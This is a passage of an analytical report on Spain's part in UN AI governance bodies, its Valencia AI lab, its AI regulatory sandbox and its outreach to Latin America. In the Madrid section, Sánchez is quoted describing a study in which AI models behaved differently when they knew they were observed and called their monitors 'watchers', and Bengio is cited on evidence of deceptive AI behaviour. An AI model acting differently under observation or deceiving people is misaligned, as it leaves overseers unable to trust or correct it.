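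The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, academics and civil society for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York alongside larger UN events. The UN advisory body had wanted two meetings a year. Participants discuss safety, human rights, human oversight, open models, help for developing countries and how different national rules can work together, but they adopt nothing binding. The co-chairs write a summary. Governments do not negotiate it, which reduces its political weight, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*.

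On the other hand, an unnegotiated summary can record a disagreement that a negotiated text would have to obscure. El Salvador and Estonia took over as co-chairs of the Dialogue for the 2026 meeting, so Spain does not run it.

### The vote on the members

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). The General Assembly appointed Guterres's list on 12 February 2026, but without the consensus it had reached in August. The United States asked for a recorded vote, in which 117 members voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 of the 193 members did not vote.

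The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should return to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The United States had already rejected the Dialogue in the Security Council the previous September and stayed away from its launch the next day.

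Ukraine's objection was narrower. It supported the Panel but not the expert Russia had nominated, who the Ukrainian delegate said helped to manage a large state-owned bank. The UN (2026) account of the meeting gives no reason for the votes of Paraguay and Tunisia.

The American complaint about regulation does not fit the text very well, because neither body can regulate anything. The objection still matters because American companies build most of the leading models, and a panel on AI risk will find it harder to influence them if their government rejects it.

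After the vote, Spain's delegate spoke on behalf of both co-facilitators and quoted Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez: "AI may be unstoppable, but it cannot be ungovernable." The delegate also offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting.

### Madrid, April 2026

The Panel accepted. Its members, who had already met online, gathered in the Congress of Deputies in Madrid on 22 April 2026. This was their first meeting in person (IE University, 2026). La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Sánchez, the foreign minister José Manuel Albares and the digital minister Óscar López among those present, but does not mention the Secretary of State.

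Sánchez (2026) devoted most of *Speech by the President of the Government of Spain* to power. He said that five companies from one country held almost 60% of the generative AI market, and that the same country had 74% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 5% for the EU. He called this "silent colonialism". He also asked how much of the $286 billion of private US investment in AI in 2025 had gone into security, and guessed that the amount was minuscule. He said Spain wanted to contribute to "responsible and human-centred" AI rather than join the AI race.

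Sánchez ended his remarks to the scientists by describing a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, in which models behaved differently when they were aware of being observed and referred to the people monitoring them as "watchers". He then said that "the future of our species is at stake". Carme Artigas had played down such fears in 2023, when she headed SEDIA, but by 2026 the prime minister was using them to argue for the UN's new panel.

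### The preliminary report and the Geneva meeting

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the appointments. The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, security, human rights, child safety and the management of AI systems. Its main warning, according to a UN (2026) press release, is that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. The Panel also describes a dilemma for governments, which need good evidence before they act but may get it too late.

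The co-chairs were blunter. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and said science could not currently rule out catastrophic harm from more capable systems. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, thought humanity would miss the promised gains if it stayed on its present course.

The UN calls the report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. Bengio had already led an international report on AI safety, published in January 2025 and also modelled on the work of the UN's climate panel. The new report covers a wider subject and has a mandate from the General Assembly, but a government that had read the earlier one would already have encountered the problem of severe risk.

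Members presented their findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The full report is due in 2027, in time for the second Dialogue and the review of the Compact. The General Assembly may then decide whether the two bodies continue in their present form.

### Doubts about inclusion and impact

Rahimi-Midani, an environmental scientist who works with UN agencies, complained that the negotiators had invited civil society, academics and companies only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. The calendar on the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page supports this, listing twelve sessions with governments and two with everybody else, plus three weeks in February 2025 for written submissions. Spain and Costa Rica ran that calendar, so some of the criticism applies to them, though governments had the final say on the text.

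Rahimi-Midani also feared that governments would choose the Panel's members. Iran had said that selection "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and others agreed in private. Global Partners Digital had liked the independent appointment committee in the May draft and saw its removal as a clear step backwards. Ukraine's complaint in February suggests the worry was reasonable.

Rahimi-Midani's other point about selection is that the limit of two members per nationality could shut out world-class experts. This point is weaker, because the Panel had plenty of talent to choose from, with 2,600 candidates for 40 places, and without a limit a few rich countries could have filled it.

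Supporters mostly answer that the bodies are young and should be judged on what they do. The UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarises the views of diplomats, officials and experts who met in New York in February 2026 to discuss how to make the bodies work. The participants did not expect the Dialogue to produce final answers at once, but they thought its credibility would depend on concrete results, even small ones. The co-chairs wanted to avoid meetings made up of prepared speeches. The participants also recommended that the Panel have clear rules on authorship and review and deal openly with disagreements. After the vote on the Panel's members, the United Kingdom similarly asked them to publish their working procedures.

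The best argument for the two bodies is still that every country has a seat in the Dialogue, including the many that belonged to none of the initiatives the UN advisory body had compared. But a seat does not come with money for computers or training, and Rahimi-Midani criticised the resolution for leaving funding to later discussions. The resolution directs the UN to support both bodies "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions.

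### The Valencia laboratory

Spain had made a similar contribution before the resolution passed. On 13 May 2025 López and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, formalised a payment of 3 million euros to Gill's department, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. González Veracruz took part in the signing. In connection with the payment, and perhaps in return for it, the UN office agreed to open a division in Valencia. The Spanish government also presented the division as part of the region's recovery from the floods of October 2024.

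*Spain signs agreement with the UN* (2025), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, calls this the most ambitious voluntary contribution any country had ever made to the UN's work on AI governance. The announcement gives no figures for other countries, so readers cannot check the claim from it. The division was to research AI standards and policies, work on classifying risks, and support the secretariat of the UN's new initiatives over the next two years.

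The laboratory became the AI Governance for Humanity Lab. In April 2026, González Veracruz met its new head, Ana García Robles, a Spaniard, in Valencia. The Secretary of State expected the laboratory to produce knowledge about AI governance and to extend the "comparative advantages" that Spain offers. This was an unusually frank statement of national interest in a UN project.

The laboratory officially opened on 28 May 2026, a year after the agreement, at a UN technology centre in Quart de Poblet, just outside Valencia. Five weeks earlier in Madrid, Sánchez had already said that Spain and the UN "have launched" it as a forum where governments and companies would jointly define standards for ethical AI. *Óscar López anima a “actuar ahora”* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, lists more modest tasks: comparing how countries govern AI, helping different sets of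 rules work together, and supporting countries in applying them. The laboratory's reports and recommendations should inform the work of scientific panels and the decisions of the General Assembly.

The ministry also describes the laboratory as a "global coordination body" ("órgano de coordinación global"), which overstates its role. Resolution 79/325 does not mention the laboratory. Gill's office, UNESCO, the UN's telecommunications agency and the Secretary-General's office share the Dialogue's secretariat, so the laboratory can contribute through Gill's office but has no authority to coordinate the others.

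The Valencia laboratory's first activity was the Valencia Dialogues, two days of technical workshops for about 60 people that began with the launch. The organisers wanted "concrete and actionable" conclusions, but the ministry's launch announcement mentions no report, standard or tool from the laboratory.

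## The Spanish sandbox and its promotion in Latin America, 2022–2026

While Spain was negotiating international texts on AI, SEDIA was building a regulatory sandbox that other governments could copy. From 2023 Spain also asked Latin American governments to work with it on AI rules, and one of the texts it promoted called for testing environments like the sandbox. The sandbox eventually produced useful guides, but there is little sign that Latin American governments copied it, and several had started work on their own earlier.

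### From launch to selection

Spain and the European Commission presented the sandbox on 27 June 2022. Companies would test the draft AI Act, and the authorities would turn the experience into practical guides, especially for small firms. Spain would share the results with the Commission and every member state, as Arellano Toledo explains in *El sandbox regulatorio en España para la implementación del Reglamento Europeo*. The partners included the Commission's research centre, the European standards bodies and Spain's data protection agency. The programme cost about 4.3 million euros, paid from Spain's post-pandemic recovery plan.

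Spain had hoped to use lessons from the sandbox to help get the Act approved during its EU presidency, but the programme was too slow. The government approved the sandbox's rules, Royal Decree 817/2023, only in November 2023, a month before negotiators reached a deal on the Act. SEDIA issued the first call for applicants in December 2024, when the Act was already in force, so the sandbox could help companies prepare for the law but could no longer test a draft of it.

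The ministry calls the Spanish sandbox the first AI sandbox in the EU. *Sandboxes para la IA en países de América Latina y Europa* (Camacho Gutiérrez, 2025), a study for the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, lists earlier programmes in Norway, from 2020, and France, from 2023, but Norway is outside the EU and both programmes were about data protection. The ministry's claim is fair if it means the first sandbox for the AI Act.

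The decree authorised SEDIA to open calls, guaranteed confidentiality and created a group of independent expert advisers. SEDIA's *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas para una inteligencia artificial* (2025), a presentation for applicants, sets out the terms of the first call. Providers could be public or private but had to be based in Spain or linked to a company there. Their systems had to be on the market or reasonably advanced. Every application had to include one to five small firms or start-ups. Social or business impact counted for 30 points out of 100, the type of organisations involved for 25, and agreement with Spain's Charter of Digital Rights for 5.

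SEDIA received 44 applications and provisionally chose 12 systems in April 2025, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025). They included:

- a credit-scoring system that uses people's bank transactions
- a tool that processes transcripts of emergency calls in Galicia
- facial recognition for video surveillance of crowds
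- a ranking of job applicants on the recruitment site InfoJobs
- an assistant for Airbus workers that answers questions about operating instructions, using Google's Gemini model
- software that monitors patients through automated phone calls.

The others covered age checks at vending machines, freelance work, transport security, the electricity grid, sleep problems and metabolic disease. The call was also open to systems for education, law enforcement and migration, but SEDIA selected none from those fields.

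### What participants did and what they received

SEDIA planned a programme of 12 or 13 months in five phases:

1. **Training.** Participants studied a guide to each legal requirement and took classes with the expert advisers.
2. **Analysis.** Each team compared its system with the requirements, identified the gaps and committed to a plan for closing them.
3. **Adaptation.** Developers changed the system in short cycles and tried it with users, while the advisers helped with technical questions.
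4. **Self-assessment.** Teams declared that they met the requirements and handed in their documents. SEDIA and AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, reviewed these, and the teams went through a simulated conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass under the Act.
5. **Monitoring.** Teams planned how to watch for problems once the system was in use, and SEDIA looked for risks in the plans.

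Participants received no legal relief. They still had to obey the laws of their sector, and the decree also requires them to follow labour, intellectual property and data protection law and makes them liable for damage to third parties. The AI Act's high-risk duties were then due to apply only from August 2026, so there were none yet to suspend. The sandbox let participants practise meeting those duties with expert advice. Access was free, but SEDIA paid them nothing. Those who finished received a certificate of participation and an evaluation report.

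Eleven of the 12 selected systems had completed the sandbox by the closing event on 12 June 2026, according to the ministry's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The ministry did not name the twelfth or explain its absence, though the rules allowed participants to withdraw. Its figures for the companies involved are also confusing. In 2026 it said the 44 applications came from 18 small firms, six start-ups and a French company, but in 2025 it had given almost the same numbers for the participants. The earlier version is more plausible, because each selected application had to include at least one small firm or start-up.

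The main result is a set of technical guides, which AESIA has published on its website for any company to use until official EU standards are available. SEDIA had also promised a report on the sandbox's results, but the closing announcement does not mention one. González Veracruz said the programme had shown that it was possible to innovate while regulating. The 11 teams did work through the requirements, but they had a lot of free help. The ministry gave no figures showing what this cost the companies or whether it made them more competitive, so it is hard to know how a small firm would manage with the guides alone.

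### The Madrid declaration and the EU-LAC Digital Alliance

Spain first promoted testing environments to Latin America in November 2023, the month it approved its own decree, through the declaration from a closed session that Artigas chaired in Madrid. Seven Latin American countries signed the declaration: Argentina, Chile, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay. The five European signatories were Belgium, Estonia, Germany, Slovenia and Spain. The European Commission and UNESCO took part in the session.

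The signatories promised to exchange good practice and hold a regular dialogue on bringing their AI rules closer. They also wanted AI to develop in Spanish, Portuguese and the other official EU languages. The declaration urged them to create innovative testing environments and share what they learned, especially to help start-ups and small firms. They were to make progress before a 2025 summit in Colombia.

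It is unclear whether the regular dialogue ever took place. The Spanish government's announcements about its main appeals to the region in 2025 and 2026 do not mention the dialogue or the declaration. Ibero-American ministers for digital affairs held their first meeting in November 2026, but that was a different group of countries.

La Moncloa described the declaration as a significant step for the EU-LAC Digital Alliance, a framework for cooperation between the EU and Latin America and the Caribbean that covers a submarine cable, satellite data, business accelerators and digital rules. It dated the alliance's creation to a summit between the two regions in July 2023. But FIIAPP's *Latin America, the Caribbean and the European Union agree* (2023), a press release from Spain's foundation for cooperation on public policy, had already reported that the alliance was announced in Bogotá on 15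 March, with Artigas among the speakers. The alliance therefore began in Bogotá, and the summit can only have confirmed or developed it.

### Later appeals to the region

After 2023 the Spanish government talked more about rights, language and power than about sandboxes. In Cartagena, Colombia, in September 2025, López proposed the alliance on digital rights. His proposal built on a digital rights charter that, as La Moncloa acknowledged, Ibero-American leaders had adopted in March 2023. At the same event, the ministry's public company Red.es presented a Digital Rights Observatory, part of a programme with a budget of 10.83 million euros. Artigas attended as a former Secretary of State.

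In Andorra the following month, Secretary of State González Veracruz called for a united position of Europe and Ibero-America on digital policy and argued that technological sovereignty depends on linguistic sovereignty. González Veracruz cited Spain's ALIA language models, saying they could help the region deal with English-language models on equal terms. The ministry's *María González Veracruz defiende en Andorra “una posición unida de Europa* (2025) also reports a commitment to technical cooperation and more closely aligned rules, but gives no project or deadline.

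López was more combative at Mexico's national university in September 2026, warning that a few countries and companies were concentrating control of AI and threatening the sovereignty of states. He proposed a "third digital way" for Europe and Ibero-America, together with countries such as Japan, based on compatible data, open models and shared supercomputing. As proof of what Spain had done, he cited the Charter and its observatory, Spain's AI law, AESIA and the UN's Scientific Panel, according to the ministry's *Óscar López* (2026). That list does not include the sandbox, although SEDIA had finished it only three months earlier. The government's accounts of the Cartagena and Andorra speeches do not mention it either.

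### The 2026 Ibero-American Summit

The appeals led to a more concrete agreement in Madrid that November. In February, López had announced an Ibero-American digital forum for the occasion in the ministry's *El Gobierno anuncia que Madrid acogerá este año el primer Foro Digital* (2026). On 3 November, ministers from the region approved a new Madrid Declaration, separate from the 2023 text, and agreed to create an Ibero-American AI Alliance. Heads of state and government backed the alliance at their summit two days later.

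The alliance has three parts, according to Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026):

- **Data.** Countries will link their data in a shared network, but each will decide what to contribute and on what terms.
- **Language models.** They will work on a common technical base that each country can adapt, drawing on ALIA and on similar projects in Portugal, Chile and Brazil. The aim is better AI in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages.
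- **Computing.** They will match existing computing capacity with projects that need it, without necessarily building new infrastructure.

Membership of the alliance is voluntary, and members will contribute money or help in kind. La Prensa's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026) reported that the declaration has 13 priorities, including safety by design, age-appropriate services and the prevention of fraud and discrimination. The alliance's three parts do not include sandboxes.

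Two of the 22 countries, Argentina and Paraguay, dissociated themselves from the AI agreement, although Argentina had signed the 2023 declaration. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, also rejected the 2026 summit's agreements on academic mobility and care. Fewer than ten Ibero-American leaders came to Madrid, according to Europa Press' *Líderes iberoamericanos rechazan la "coerción" en la región* (2026). The secretary-general of the Ibero-American conference, Andrés Allamand, called the reservations "absolutely normal". Ruiz Devesa (2026), in *La cumbre del relanzamiento iberoamericano*, judged the summit positive overall but warned that governments still had to carry out many of its measures.

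Spain can take credit for hosting the talks and getting 20 countries to agree, though López was the host and SEDIA's part in the drafting is unclear. Latin American governments were also cooperating without Spain. In June 2026 more than 20 countries adopted a roadmap on AI ethics in Santo Domingo, with support from UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank. It covers regulation, work, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure, and creates a group of disinformation specialists. SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) mentions no Spanish role. Uruguayan researcher Federico Lecumberry noted that the roadmap did not include the word "sovereignty", which was central to Spain's appeals.

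### Did Latin America copy the sandbox?

Camacho Gutiérrez compared AI sandboxes in four European countries with existing or planned ones in seven Latin American countries. The table shows Spain and the three most developed Latin American cases as of May 2024.

| Country | Date | Legal basis | Authority | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Launched June 2022, decree November 2023 | Royal Decree 817/2023 | SEDIA | Practise meeting the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements |
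| Colombia, data protection | First round August 2021 | The authority's reading of its existing powers | Data protection authority | Advise AI projects on privacy |
| Colombia, general rules | December 2021 | Law 2069 of 2020 and Decree 1732 of 2021 | Regulators in each sector | Test innovations with temporary relief from some rules |
| Brazil | Public consultation from 2023 | The authority's existing powers | Data protection authority | Test how a rule on automated decisions applies to generative AI |
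| Chile | Concept paper 2021, bill May 2024 | None until the bill passes | Authorities within their own fields | Test AI before sale and learn for future laws |

Colombia's first sandbox opened ten months before Spain announced its own. Argentina had included sandboxes in its national AI plan in 2019, and Mexico had proposed a data-sharing sandbox in 2018. Peru and the Dominican Republic also planned to use sandboxes, but neither had designed one in detail.

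The region's main models came from outside Spain. Camacho Gutiérrez traces them to the OECD, whose AI Principles recommend controlled experiments, and to CAF, which advised governments or helped write their plans. The United Kingdom's earlier fintech sandboxes were also an influence. Brazil's and Chile's concept papers cite Colombia as a success, but this overstates its record. Colombia's data protection authority accepted two projects in 2021, one in 2022 and apparently none in 2023, and published no results. Spain has a better record, with 11 completed systems and public guides.

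Chile's 2024 bill is the most likely case of European influence. Its wording is very close to the EU AI Act's where it describes testing a system for a limited period before it goes on sale, under a plan agreed with the authorities. But Chile could have taken this wording directly from the Act, and Spain had not yet admitted any participants to its sandbox. The study's data end too early to rule out later borrowing from Spain, whose guides are now available.

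Spain could also have spread its sandbox design through technical assistance. In 2023, FIIAPP described assistance in which specialists from Spain's data protection agency were to advise on digital policy under a European programme. Neither FIIAPP nor Camacho Gutiérrez describes SEDIA as helping a Latin American government design a sandbox.

### Definitions and people's rights

Camacho Gutiérrez complains that "sandbox" is used for very different things. In academic writing it usually means a scheme in which the authorities relax some rules so that companies can experiment. Colombia's 2021 decree fits this definition, but Spain's sandbox and several others mainly offer advice. Camacho Gutiérrez asks why regulators who only explain the law need a special legal structure instead of their ordinary power to give guidance.

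Spain had reasonable grounds for a sandbox because the requirements were new, few people knew how to apply them, and SEDIA needed experience with real systems to write useful guides. A decree also made the terms public. Of the four European programmes in the study, only Spain's had a legal text explaining why the authorities thought a sandbox was necessary.

The study also found that none of the sandboxes defined innovation clearly or gave special consideration to small firms. The criticism about innovation still applies, since SEDIA awarded up to 20 points for innovation or technical complexity without saying in its presentation what counted as innovative. The call for applicants, issued after the study's data was collected, required every application to include small firms or start-ups, so the criticism about small firms no longer applies.

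On human rights, Camacho Gutiérrez argues that governments focus too much on innovation and too little on the people on whom companies test their products. Those people may not know they are part of an experiment, and may struggle to get compensation if it harms them. The Spanish decree mentions fundamental rights but does not explain in detail how to protect them while testing high-risk systems.

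Spain's rules meet part of this objection. They suspend no protections, and they make participants pay for damage. But a person has to know about a test before claiming compensation, and SEDIA promised to keep the information participants provided permanently confidential. This confidentiality matters more for a system that recognises faces in a crowd than for one that answers Airbus workers' questions. Spain could borrow ideas from Latin American governments. Colombia's decree requires at least 15 days of public consultation on each sandbox project, and Brazil's data protection authority proposed an advisory committee that would include civil society. Spain's expert advisers were there to help participants with technical problems, not to represent the public.

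The AI bill that Spain's government approved on 26 May 2026 would go further than the decree by letting other supervisory authorities open sandboxes in their own sectors and requiring the bodies responsible for fundamental rights to take part in all of them. AESIA also plans new calls under the bill. This makes another of the study's concerns more pressing in Spain, namely that an agency that has advised a company on compliance may find it harder to penalise it later.
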